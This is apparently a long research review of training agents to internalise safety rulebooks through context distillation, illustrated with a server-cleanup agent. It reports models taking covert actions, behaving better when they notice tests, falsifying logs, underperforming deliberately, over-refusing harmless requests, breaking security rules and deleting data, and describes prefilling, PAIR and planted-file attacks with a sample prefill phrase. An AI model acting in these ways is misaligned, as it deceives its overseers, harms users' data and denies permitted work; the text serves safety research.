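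The speaker also saw signs that o3 sometimes justified an exception so that it could finish the task. An operations agent that needs to free 30 GB might likewise reason that a directory named `old_dumps` is obviously redundant. An agent could also mislead an operator by citing a rule it misremembers, much like the citations of missing guidance that Liu and colleagues found. A developer who wants to keep citations in the log could number the rules and have ordinary software compare each citation with the current text of the rule.

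### Whether the models noticed the tests

A model can pass a deception test by being honest in general or by being honest only when it recognizes the test. After the anti-scheming training, the models more often wrote that they were being tested for honesty or alignment. o3 did so in about 5% of runs, up from about 2% before the training.

To estimate how mentions of being tested affect behavior, the researchers edited the model's chains of thought. When they removed these mentions and let the model continue, the rate of covert actions in those runs rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted mentions into runs that lacked them, the rate fell from 24% to 18%.

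A rough calculation suggests that these mentions explain little of o3's improvement. The share of runs containing them rose by about 3 percentage points after training. Even if all of those additional runs would otherwise have involved covert action, that would account for only 3 of the 12.6 points by which the covert action rate fell. If awareness lowers the chance of covert action by 11 points, as in the first editing experiment, it would account for about 0.3 points. But the calculation leaves out any awareness that the model didn't write down.

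It also fails for models that mention tests more often. The speaker said in the talk that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned them in 54% of cases by the strictest measure, often enough that awareness of being tested could explain even a large improvement.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, traced the awareness to an earlier stage. During part of o3's training on general capabilities, before any safety training, the share of alignment evaluation runs in which o3 mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also studied what they call metagaming, a broader category that covers reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario.

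In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between capability training and o3's release, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the released model has better reasons for behaving well or has just stopped writing such thoughts down. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%, so more thought about oversight doesn't always come with better behavior.

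The same problem could affect a test of server cleanup. A disposable copy of a server may have a placeholder host name and no other users, and an agent may be more careful when it notices these signs. The developer could make the copy more realistic and repeat the editing experiment on cleanup runs, but the editing requires the agent's chain of thought to be readable by people and to reflect what the agent is responding to.

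### Dangers that no rule names

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi argues that the method helps an aligned AI avoid mistakes within a written framework, but only helps a misaligned AI do the wrong thing. That objection matters less for routine operations, where an agent with acceptable goals often just overlooks a danger. The argument also assumes that the framework covers what matters, but no set of rules covers every way to damage a server.

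In a comment on the post, a reader raises the related problem of how likely a forbidden outcome must be before the agent has to refuse. Under the anti-scheming specification, the model must assume a violation when in doubt. This can work for deception, because an agent can nearly always tell the truth. But most server commands carry some risk, so applying the same rule to them would stop the agent constantly.

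Copied reasoning could instead teach the agent to weigh the risk. If an action has probability $p$ of causing a loss that takes time $L$ to repair, and asking first takes time $k$, the agent should ask when $pL>k$. Suppose there is a 2% chance that `old_dumps` holds the only copies of data that would take 200 hours to recreate. The expected loss is 4 hours, far more than the ten minutes a question might take, so the agent should ask. Reversibility matters because it makes $L$ small. Clearing the package cache, for example, can be undone with at most a few minutes of downloading, so the agent should go ahead.

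Waiting can also cause harm. If the disk will fill up and crash the database before anyone replies, the agent needs a reversible step to take in the meantime, such as moving files to another disk.

This kind of reasoning would matter most in situations the rulebook doesn't mention. Suppose an agent is tidying a store of passwords and keys and finds an encryption key that no program has used for a year. Deleting it would free almost no space and break nothing that is running, but it might make last year's backups permanently unreadable. A student that copied only actions may have learned to list files before deleting them, which doesn't help here. One that copied reasoning may have learned to ask whether it could restore what it is about to remove and what else depends on it, which would lead it to the backups.

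The student might also copy the wording of safety reasoning without learning the judgment behind it. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared students trained on policy reasoning written by a single model with students trained on reasoning produced by several AI agents deliberating together. The two groups had similar safety rates, but the single-model group refused many more harmless requests. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to incomplete, superficial reasoning. A server agent with the same fault might write "this can't be undone" before every deletion and ask for permission each time.

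Jin and colleagues' results suggest using contrasting cases, such as a key that protects old backups and one whose data has already moved to a new key. To see whether the reasoning itself helps, a developer could train one student on the teacher's reasoning and actions and another on the actions alone, then test both on kinds of irreversible loss that neither the rules nor the cases mention.

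## Which words carry the effect of a safety prompt

In a chat, a safety prompt mainly affects the first few words of a model's reply. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* and designed OPSA, a training method that exploits it. Their results help show whether a student learns everything a safety prompt does or only the easiest patterns. But the researchers tested single requests that a model should either answer or refuse, whereas an agent's caution may depend on one command 40 steps into a task.

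### Refusals recorded under an instruction

Fu and colleagues compare OPSA with an off-policy method for reasoning models from *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026). Training a model to reason better can make it less safe. Lee, Park and colleagues suspected that such a model can still recognize a harmful request, but complies because of its tendency to follow instructions.

The researchers put a short instruction in front of each harmful request: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The model then wrote its reasoning and its answer. It answered harmless requests without any instruction. The researchers used a separate safety classifier to filter out unsafe answers, then fine-tuned the model on the rest with the instruction removed.

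For Qwen3-8B, the share of harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 35.1% to 9.1%, and the average reasoning score rose slightly, from 76.1 to 78.4. The average of three harmful-answer rates and the rate of refusing harmless requests fell from 19.6% to 4.5% with the instruction, but rose to 21.3% when the researchers only filtered answers written without it. That filter kept a request only if all five sampled answers were safe. A request the model handles safely 60% of the time passes the filter with probability $0.6^5\approx 8\%$, so the data came mostly from requests the model already handled well. Anthropic's filtered dilemmas probably taught little for a similar reason.

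The reasoning before a refusal can matter as much as the refusal. Removing it from the training refusals raised the post-training combined rate from 29.5% to 44.4% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and from 19.1% to 33.7% for an 8-billion-parameter one. For the smallest Qwen3 model, however, removing it lowered the rate slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%.

### A teacher that scores the student's own words

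OPSA makes the training on-policy, with a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher. The student writes an answer $y$ to each request $q$, and the teacher scores it with a safety context $c_q$ in its prompt. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{q}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\sum_{t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid c_q,q,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\big),$$

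where $\bar\theta$ stands for the frozen weights. There are two contexts. For a harmful request, the teacher reads that its only allowed action is to refuse, without offering a safer version, an academic discussion or a partial answer. For a harmless request, it reads that the request is safe and that it must not refuse or add disclaimers. A student trained only on harmful requests could lower its loss by refusing everything, and the second context pushes against that.

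The formula uses forward KL, but the main experiments averaged forward and reverse KL. The choice barely changed the smallest model's overall safety score, which was 88.8 with forward KL, 88.5 with reverse KL and 88.2 with the average. Forward KL led to fewer harmful answers but more unnecessary refusals than averaging the two did. *PolicyAlign* (2026) describes a similar method in which the teacher is given a written safety policy that is more like a rulebook.

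The contexts that Fu and colleagues give the teacher include whether each request is harmful. The student has to infer this on its own, which is often easy in chat. A rulebook gives an agent's teacher much less help, because it doesn't identify which directory holds the only copy of a database. The teacher, like the student, then has to detect the danger itself and may fail.

### Where the prompted and unprompted models differ

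Fu and colleagues measured where in a reply the refusal context has its effect. They took 500 replies that Qwen3-0.6B had written to harmful requests without that context. At each token, they compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the context, averaging the KL divergence in both directions. The divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30.

The tokens with the largest gaps included "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", which often open a compliant reply, and "Title" and a double asterisk, which often open a formatted document. Most of each token's gap remained after the researchers subtracted the average gap at the positions where the token appeared, so position alone didn't explain the gaps.

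ThinkSafe training closed the gap for several of the usual opening words, but less fully for formatting marks and for alternative tokens that spell the same word. For example, a model may have one token for "Sure" at the start of a line and another for "Sure" after a space. OPSA closed more of these gaps. So fine-tuning on fixed samples taught the model some easy patterns better than their variants, even though a title can lead into the same harmful answer as "Sure".

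This evidence is limited because it comes from one very small model and measures both students against the teacher that OPSA is designed to match. The refusal context also calls for only a brief refusal, so its effect is largest at the start. A context that called for careful partial answers might spread its effect over the whole reply. The later words may still be harmful even if the gap is small after 30 tokens, because the teacher's predictions depend on what the student has already written, and after several sentences of compliance the teacher may continue complying.

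In models that reason before answering, the words that determine whether the model refuses can be in the reasoning itself. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) took requests where the reasoning had determined whether the model refused, kept the first part of that reasoning, and repeatedly regenerated the rest. In a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For a request about identity theft, reasoning that began "someone is asking me how to" led to refusal, while "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" led to compliance. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, the outcome became fixed more gradually. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in poorly aligned reasoning models, the internal signal for refusal drops sharply in the last few tokens of the reasoning.

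### Choosing a context before training

A teacher can't make a student safer if its context barely changes its own behavior. Fu and colleagues therefore test contexts on the frozen model first. Their measure, the teacher flip rate, is the share of $N$ harmful requests for which a context turns an unsafe answer into a safe one:

$$\mathrm{TFR}(c)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer } i \text{ is unsafe without } c \text{ and safe with } c\big]$$

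GPT-5.5 wrote 30 contexts that varied in strength, length and style, and three of them were used to train students. Each cell below gives the flip rate, followed by the share of harmful answers on HarmBench after training.

| Context | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | R1-Distill-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence: never comply, refuse silently | 11% → 73% | 19% → 42% | 9% → 76% |
| Refuse in one short sentence, with no academic or hypothetical answers | 71% → 11% | 58% → 16% | 35% → 40% |
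| Refuse briefly, with a longer list of forbidden alternatives | 78% → 5% | 66% → 9% | 54% → 35% |

In each model, higher flip rates went with less harm after training, and the rank correlation was perfect. But three contexts would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, and the three models are not independent tests because the contexts ranked the same way in all of them. The flip rate looks useful for rejecting weak contexts but less well tested for choosing between strong ones.

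Over-refusal rose with the flip rate in Fu and colleagues' averages, although they say it did not. On one set of harmless requests, the refusal rate of Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0% with the weakest context to 19% with the strongest, and that of Qwen3-0.6B rose from 0.3% to 23.5%. The flip rate doesn't measure this because it covers only harmful requests, so a context that made the teacher refuse everything would get the highest possible score.

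An agent developer could adapt the measure by running dangerous tasks with and without a rulebook, but would have to account for outcomes that change by chance. Suppose the base model causes harm in 20% of runs. With a rulebook that had no effect, $0.2\times0.8=16\%$ of independent pairs of runs would still flip from unsafe to safe. With a rulebook that lowered the rate to 5%, 19% would flip, which is only slightly more. Subtracting the flips from safe to unsafe gives the true reductions, 0 and 15 percentage points. The developer would also need a matching harmless version of each task.

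Some contexts don't need to go into the weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* that a one-sentence reminder raised Qwen3-8B's rate of safe answers from 68.9% to 84.2%, but also raised over-refusal from 5.1% to 12.7%. They argue that training on reasoning full of safety rules teaches a model to associate recalling a rule with refusing. They instead trained the model to decide when to look up the rules, and it reached 99.0% safe answers with 4.3% over-refusal. An agent could similarly learn when to look up its rules, but it would still need access to them.

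### Safety, reasoning and over-refusal

Fu and colleagues trained five models with each method, using requests from the same source. Harmful answers are averaged over three tests, refusals of harmless requests over two, and reasoning scores over five tests of mathematics, science and code.

| Model | Harmful answers (base / ThinkSafe / OPSA) | Harmless requests refused (ThinkSafe / OPSA) | Reasoning score (base / ThinkSafe / OPSA) |
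|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% / 19.0% / 15.4% | 14.8% / 6.4% | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% / 13.8% / 3.9% | 4.6% / 11.9% | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% / 1.1% / 1.9% | 8.1% / 6.2% | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% / 42.0% / 32.3% | 13.9% / 6.3% | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% / 10.0% / 8.8% | 8.0% / 4.1% | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

Safety training can reduce a model's reasoning ability, a loss researchers call the safety tax. On average, models lost about 3.5 points with ThinkSafe and 0.4 with OPSA. Four of the five models also gave fewer harmful answers with OPSA than with ThinkSafe. But both methods made the models refuse harmless requests more often. Before training, every model refused less than 2% of them. The results don't include the base models with the safety context in their prompts, so they don't show how much of the prompt's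 effect training retained.

Fu and colleagues attribute OPSA's advantage to training on the student's own text. But OPSA also compares full probability distributions, while ThinkSafe learns from single sampled tokens, and it gives the teacher a special context for harmless requests. Either difference could explain part of the gain. Lee, Park and colleagues compared on-policy training with ThinkSafe on Qwen3-0.6B, using their milder instruction, and found almost no difference in safety. The combined rate was 28.9% for on-policy training and 29.7% for ThinkSafe. On-policy training took 37.2 hours, compared with about 3 hours for ThinkSafe.

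*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) separately supports on-policy training. Its teacher was a different model that had learned safety during pretraining, and on-policy distillation transferred more of that safety than off-policy distillation did.

### What happens under attack

If safety depends on the first few words, an attacker can try to supply them. In a prefilling attack, the attacker makes the model's reasoning begin with a phrase such as "Okay, let's provide clear instructions to assist the user". This attack succeeded in 13–53% of attempts on the five base models, 0.2–14.3% after ThinkSafe and 0–3.6% after OPSA.

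The models could still refuse after a bad opening, which suggests that OPSA taught them more than how to open safely. On-policy training may explain this, because the student practices recovering from its own bad openings.

OPSA did less well against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers. It beat ThinkSafe on only two of the five models. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded in 0.7% of attempts on the OPSA-trained Qwen3-8B, but 61.6% of the harmful requests got through in at least one of 339 attempts, compared with 90.6% for ThinkSafe.

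### From opening words to commands

Learning to refuse in words doesn't guarantee safe actions. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models matched requests with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, 10–52% led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a refusal in the same turn. In the same study, training on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless examples, with no tool calls, reduced harmful calls in some models, but two others stopped using tools even for harmless requests.

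The closest evidence on where an agent's safety is decided comes from simulated household tasks. In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let an agent act until it broke a safety rule, for example by leaving a sink running, then returned the simulator to the step that caused the violation. Another model gave the agent short feedback, and the agent chose a safer action. They then trained the agent to choose that action without the feedback, which amounts to context distillation for a single decision.

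The untrained agent completed 1 of 32 test tasks safely. After training to imitate the safer actions, it completed 7 safely, and after training to prefer the safer action to the original one at the same step, it completed 9. After training on the contrast between whole safe and unsafe runs, it completed none safely. The difference between 7 and 9 is too small to show which method is better, but training on the decisive step clearly helped.

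Imitation could also produce caution without good judgment. On a task that required wiping a dirty plate before putting a peach on it, the imitating agent wiped the plate but then placed the peach repeatedly. The contrast method also helped less with unfamiliar hazards. In a second simulator, accuracy on property-damage hazards rose from 3.4% to 42.8%, but accuracy on falls and trips, for which the method had produced no training pairs, rose only from 0% to 7.8%.

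A few steps may also decide the outcome of a server agent's run, but the gap between teacher and student may not show which ones. In *Teacher–Student Gaps Are Not Enough*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a small agent with a larger model as its teacher. At sampled steps, they tried both the student's action and the teacher's, then let the student finish the task. Where the gap was largest, the teacher's action turned failure into success in 8.8% of cases and success into failure in 10.8%. Where the gap was smallest, the choice of action still changed the outcome in 7.6% of cases. *Progress-Aware On-Policy Distillation for Multimodal Agents* (2026) similarly found that the gap predicted later outcomes no better than chance across 28,952 tool-calling turns. Both studies measured task success rather than safety, but a small gap could also precede a command that destroys data.

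Repeating Fu and colleagues' measurement on agents would require lining up the runs at the dangerous command instead of by token position. Suppose each cleanup run has 12,000 tokens and a single gap of 0.96 nats at the dangerous command, which falls at a random position. Averaging by token position would give a gap of only $0.96/12{,}000=0.00008$ nats, while lining up the runs at the command would show the full 0.96.

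Command names might then work like opening words. A student could learn to pause before running `rm`, the usual Linux delete command, but not before running `find -delete` or a short Python script that removes the same files. This is a guess, but Kovalenko and Redchych's models seem to have tied their confirmations to tool names in much the same way. A developer should therefore test the same deletion in several forms.

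An agent also has less chance to recover from a mistake than a chat model does. A chat model that has written "Sure" can still refuse in the next sentence, but an agent can't undo a deletion by stopping afterward. On-policy training would have to correct the agent before it issues the command, for instance while it is planning to skip a check.

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) points out that actions that look reasonable one at a time can add up to an unsafe outcome. An agent might delete `old_dumps` because the archive server has copies, then clear the archive 20 steps later because it assumes the database server still has the dumps. Training the agent to pause at a particular word or command wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would need to remember what it had already deleted.

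## Does the distilled model equal the prompted one, and what happens when the prompt returns?

Several of the experiments described so far left out the prompted model's score, so they can't show whether the distilled model matched it. Two studies from 2026 measured the base, prompted and distilled models on the same tests. Ye and colleagues found that distilled models scored higher than prompted ones. *When Context Returns* reused their code and most of their tasks, but found that distilled models usually fell slightly short of prompted ones and often did worse once the prompt was added back.

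The tasks were exam questions, judgments about offensive text, mathematics and small puzzle games. None gave a model the chance to destroy data, so any conclusions about operations agents are inferences.

### On-policy context distillation

Ye and colleagues call their method on-policy context distillation, or OPCD. The student writes responses without the prompt, and training lowers the reverse KL to a teacher that has the prompt. The teacher was a frozen copy of the original model, and the researchers computed the KL over only the student's 256 most likely tokens at each position. They ran 50 training steps with 128 responses each, without giving the student correct answers to learn from. The student won 53.9% of games in one puzzle with the frozen teacher, but 18.8% when the teacher shared the student's changing weights.

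For comparison, the researchers also trained students off-policy with forward KL. The table shows accuracy on about 500 test questions per task.

| Task and model | Base | Prompted | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
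| Harmful text, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Harmful text, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Harmful text, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

The medical prompt asks for careful, evidence-based answers to multiple-choice questions. The prompt for harmful text, which the researchers call a safety prompt, advises the model on how to judge statements, such as by separating fact from opinion and paying attention to tone. The model then classifies text as hateful or offensive, or as neither, which is little evidence of how carefully a model acts.

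Every distilled model beat the prompted model it learned from. Retention calculated from accuracy instead of harm rates ranges from 1.35 to 2.56 for the on-policy students. However, the base Llama-3.2-3B scored only 30.7% on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would score about 50%, perhaps because many of its answers were in the wrong format. *When Context Returns* reports 60.8% for the same base model, so much of the increase from 30.7% to 69.5% may not reflect better judgment.

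### How a student can beat its teacher

Since the training used no correct answers, a student that matched its teacher exactly would get the same score. Ye and colleagues point out that the student trains on inputs that the prompted model never receives. This training can make its output more consistent, which alone can raise its score.

Suppose a teacher answers yes-or-no questions. On 80% of them it is right 70% of the time, and on the rest it is right 30% of the time. If it answers each question once, it scores $0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.3=62\%$ on average. A student that always gives the teacher's more common answer to each question scores 80% without having learned anything new.

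Two other experiments support this explanation. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) improved models' coding by fine-tuning them on their own solutions, without a teacher or any test of whether the solutions worked. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trained a model to give the answers it already favored more often. This raised its scores on two mathematics tests by about 10 and 15 points, and a teacher four times as large did no better.

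The same steadiness could make an agent worse at noticing rare hazards. Suppose 95% of its tasks contain a familiar hazard that the teacher catches 90% of the time, and 5% contain a subtle one that the teacher catches 30% of the time. The teacher catches 87% of the hazards overall. A student that always does what the teacher usually does catches 95%, but it misses every subtle one. A higher average therefore doesn't show that the student is better at judging new hazards.

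Ye and colleagues also chose their results in a way that favored the students over the base and prompted models. They saved a version of each student every two steps and averaged the three best test scores out of about 25. If chance alone moved each version's score by about one point, this choice would add about 1.6 points to the student's result.

*When Context Returns* averaged the last three saved versions instead. On the question-answering tasks, it also had the models pick the most likely token at every step, which removes some of the benefit of steadiness. Under these conditions, the distilled model scored below the prompted one in seven of eight comparisons. On medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.8% without the prompt, 79.2% with it and 77.1% after distillation, for a retention of 0.84. On harmful text, the scores were 74.1%, 77.5% and 75.3%, for a retention of 0.35, though that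 figure is very uncertain with about 500 questions per test. Still, these results are a better guide for a developer than the retention figures above 1, because nobody picked the best versions after seeing the test scores.

### Games and unrelated instructions

The games are closer to an agent's work because the model acts over several turns and can make mistakes it can't undo. In Frozen Lake, it must cross a small grid without stepping into a hole. In Sokoban, it must push a box to a target without trapping it against a wall. The prompt contained lessons the model had drawn from earlier games.

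| Game | Base | Prompted | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% |

The on-policy students led the prompted models by about nine games in Frozen Lake and seven in Sokoban. With only 128 games per test, these leads are too small to show that the students played better, but they clearly kept most of the prompt's benefit.

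Gou and colleagues' on-policy students, by contrast, kept almost none of the benefit of experience in their text games. One possible reason for the difference is that the grids here are tiny and offer only four moves, so a student often tries a good move by chance and the teacher can reinforce it. If an agent never looks for a second backup, the teacher has no such action to reinforce.

Ye and colleagues also used IF-Eval, a standard test, to check whether the students could still follow unrelated instructions. After training on lessons from mathematics or the games, on-policy students lost 0.4–0.6 points and off-policy students lost 0.5–1.9. Other skills may suffer more. *When Context Returns* reports that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on harmful text fell substantially after it was trained on the medical prompt with the same on-policy method.

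### Putting the prompt back

If a model has fully absorbed a prompt, restoring the prompt should change nothing. *When Context Returns* tested this in 14 combinations of task and model. In eight of them, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and made many previously correct answers wrong, which the paper calls context-induced degradation. In the other six, the prompt either still helped or made little difference.

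The table shows eight of the 14 combinations. "Answers lost" is the share of correct answers (or won games) that became wrong when the prompt returned. The anchored models had an extra training term, explained below.

| Task and model | Base, with prompt | Distilled, no prompt | Distilled, with prompt | Anchored, with prompt | Answers lost (distilled / anchored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 79.2% | 77.1% | 75.0% | 77.9% | 10.8% / 4.0% |
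| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.2% | 74.8% | 65.3% | 75.3% | 15.7% / 1.6% |
| Harmful text, Llama-3.1-8B | 77.5% | 75.3% | 74.2% | 76.6% | 7.5% / 4.2% |
| Harmful text, Llama-3.2-3B | 74.1% | 73.8% | 77.5% | 74.4% | 4.8% / 2.0% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 43.0% | 51.8% | 40.6% | 50.5% | 22.1% / 8.1% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-4B | 75.8% | 63.8% | 52.6% | 65.4% | 41.2% / 19.7% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B with a 4B teacher | 10.9% | 73.4% | 86.5% | 70.1% | 5.6% / 13.3% |
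| Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | 63.4% | 61.7% | 61.6% | 62.0% | 15.9% / 14.3% |

When both models had the prompt, the distilled model scored lower than the base model in 10 of the 14 combinations. This is the relevant comparison for an operator who intends to keep the prompt. The worst case was Qwen3-4B in Frozen Lake. With the prompt, it won 75.8% of games before distillation and 52.6% afterward.

The share of answers lost overstates the problem, because almost any change to a prompt flips some answers. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that irrelevant text can improve a model's results on some questions and worsen them on others while its average accuracy stays the same. For Qwen3-8B, the medical prompt was just "You are a helpful assistant", yet restoring it made 3.7% of correct answers wrong. The games add noise because the model samples its moves. A model that won 52.6% of Frozen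 Lake games purely by chance would lose 47.4% of the boards it had won before, more than the 41.2% in the table. The fall in the overall win rate, from 63.8% to 52.6%, is better evidence of real harm.

Other kinds of training can have the same effect. In *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a policy for using 13 tools, with text about the policy, worked examples and reinforcement learning. The trained model scored 81.1% without the policy in its prompt and 66.8% with it. The base model scored 21.5%, so restoring the policy undid only part of the gain.

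### Why the usual objective allows it

On-policy context distillation compares the student without the prompt, $p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$, to the teacher with it, $p(\cdot\mid c,x)$. The student with the prompt, $p_\theta(\cdot\mid c,x)$, doesn't appear in the loss. It uses the same weights, so training changes its behavior too, but no term in the loss controls how.

A simple model shows one way this could go wrong for a safety rulebook. Suppose that on tasks the user has already authorized, the base model asks an unnecessary question 2% of the time and the prompted model 10% of the time. In log-odds, the prompt adds

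$$\ln\frac{0.10}{0.90}-\ln\frac{0.02}{0.98}\approx1.69.$$

After distillation, the student asks 10% of the time without the prompt. If restoring the prompt still adds 1.69 to the log-odds of asking, the student asks 38% of the time, because the rules are effectively applied twice, through the weights and through the prompt.

It is unknown whether a distilled rulebook behaves like this, but safety prompts can have a similar effect on models that already have safety training. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), adding a safety prompt raised the share of harmless requests refused from 4.7% to 11.7% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2.

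### No-Context Anchoring

The remedy in *When Context Returns* is called No-Context Anchoring. It adds a term that penalizes the student for behaving differently when the prompt is present:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPCD}}+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{sg}[p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)]\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid c,x)\big)$$

Here $\beta$, usually 0.5, sets the strength of the penalty. The symbol sg ("stop gradient") treats the student's unprompted behavior as a fixed target within each update, so the new term can only pull the prompted behavior toward it. The term reuses responses the student has already written, so the only extra computation is one more forward pass per training step.

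A more obvious remedy is to train the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt. When the researchers tried this on medical questions, accuracy with the prompt dropped to about 66% early in training and recovered slowly. This training may also leave the student inconsistent. If the teacher sometimes makes a backup and sometimes asks the user, the student could learn to make backups without the prompt and ask the user with it, while staying fairly close to the teacher in both cases.

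Anchoring reduced the share of answers lost in 12 of 14 combinations. The average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points. The share of questions answered correctly both with and without the prompt rose by 5.3 points. Accuracy without the prompt mostly held steady or improved. Each result comes from a single training run.

The researchers also prove that if the divergence between the two behaviors averages $D$ nats per response, restoring the prompt changes the probability of any outcome by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ on average. Guaranteeing a change of at most 10 percentage points requires $D\leq0.02$. For a cleanup run of 12,000 tokens, that allows less than 0.000002 nats per token, so the guarantee is of little use for long runs. Length may also be a problem in practice. On harmful text, larger students wrote longer responses and lost more correct answers, and the researchers suspect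 that small differences build up as a response gets longer.

Anchoring also worsens performance when the prompt still helps. In Frozen Lake, the 1.7-billion-parameter student won 86.5% of games with the prompt after ordinary distillation, but 70.1% after anchoring. This matters for a safety rulebook because an agent may still need it for unfamiliar dangers. In the constructed cleanup example, the distilled agent caused harm in 17% of runs with held-out hazards, and restoring the rulebook lowered that to 8%. If anchoring carried over to those hazards, the harm rate with the rulebook would rise from 8% back toward 17%. The researchers suggest adjusting the anchor to how much the student has absorbed. For example, a developer could apply it only to tasks where the distilled agent is already as careful as its teacher.

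### New rules and opposite rules

Operators who restate a rulebook in the prompt usually change it by adding exceptions, replacing sections or giving instructions that contradict it. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* tested the most drastic change, giving a model trained on one business policy an entirely new one in its prompt. Qwen3-32B succeeded on 53% of tasks when it relied on a policy in its prompt. After training on worked examples of the old policy, it succeeded on at most 2% of tasks under the new one. Extra training on text about the old policy raised this to at most 8%.

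The model's IF-Eval score barely changed, from 44% before training to 42–47% after. A general test of instruction following, like the one Ye and colleagues used, can therefore miss a model's inability to follow new rules on the tasks it was trained on.

Training doesn't have to make a model this rigid. Wang and colleagues changed some of their tool-use rules after training and put the new ones in the prompt. Their model scored 63.0%, compared with 38.7% for a model trained only on worked examples and 19.4% for the base model. Reinforcement learning accounted for part of the difference, perhaps because the model had explored many responses instead of memorizing a few.

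It is unclear whether trained caution would hold up against a prompt that encourages recklessness, but *Open Character Training* (2025) is somewhat encouraging. It found that personalities trained into a model's weights survived instructions to drop them better than personalities set by a system prompt did. That result may not carry over to safety rules, because a personality shows in every sentence, while a safety rule may matter only once in a long agent run.

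Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested coding agents whose instructions went against security or privacy. One rule told the agent to skip a security check to make the software faster. Each session had 12 requests, and in some sessions comments in the code argued against the rule. With these comments, GPT-5 mini went from obeying the speed rule to breaking it in every run by the ninth request. It rarely broke rules that favored security, even when comments argued against them.

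Without the comments, the agents mostly obeyed even the rules that went against security or privacy. The values they had learned in training usually prevailed only when something in the code supported them. In one test, Grok Code Fast 1 even drifted away from protecting privacy, exporting personal data that its instructions told it to anonymize. These values came from the developers' general training rather than a distilled rulebook, but the results suggest that a reckless prompt might override distilled caution too. They also suggest that a false warning in a file might lead a cautious agent to disobey a legitimate operator.

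A developer should therefore test the distilled agent with the prompts that operators will use. These include the full rulebook, a short paraphrase of it, a version with a new exception, and a product prompt that emphasizes speed. Each prompt should be tested on both dangerous tasks and closely matched harmless ones. The developer should also test the base model with the same prompts, since it may do better with the rulebook than the distilled model does.

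The position of the rules in the context also needs testing. In *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), when instructions about tool use and file writing conflicted, models followed a policy at the start of the system prompt less often than the same words in a user's message. This held in all 26 model settings tested. Some models followed the policy considerably more often when it came after the competing instruction. But an attacker can exploit this tendency to favor later instructions by planting one in a file that the agent reads after the policy.

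## What filtered trajectories still teach

Developers usually filter trajectories by what the agent did, for example by discarding runs that deleted the wrong files. But the prompt also affects how the teacher reasons and which options it considers, and traces of that influence can remain in runs that pass the filter. If the prompt is a safety rulebook, a student might learn from those traces to be more careful than the recorded actions show. Most of the direct evidence concerns the opposite case, in which students picked up bad habits from well-behaved examples.

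### Honest solutions written under a prompt to cheat

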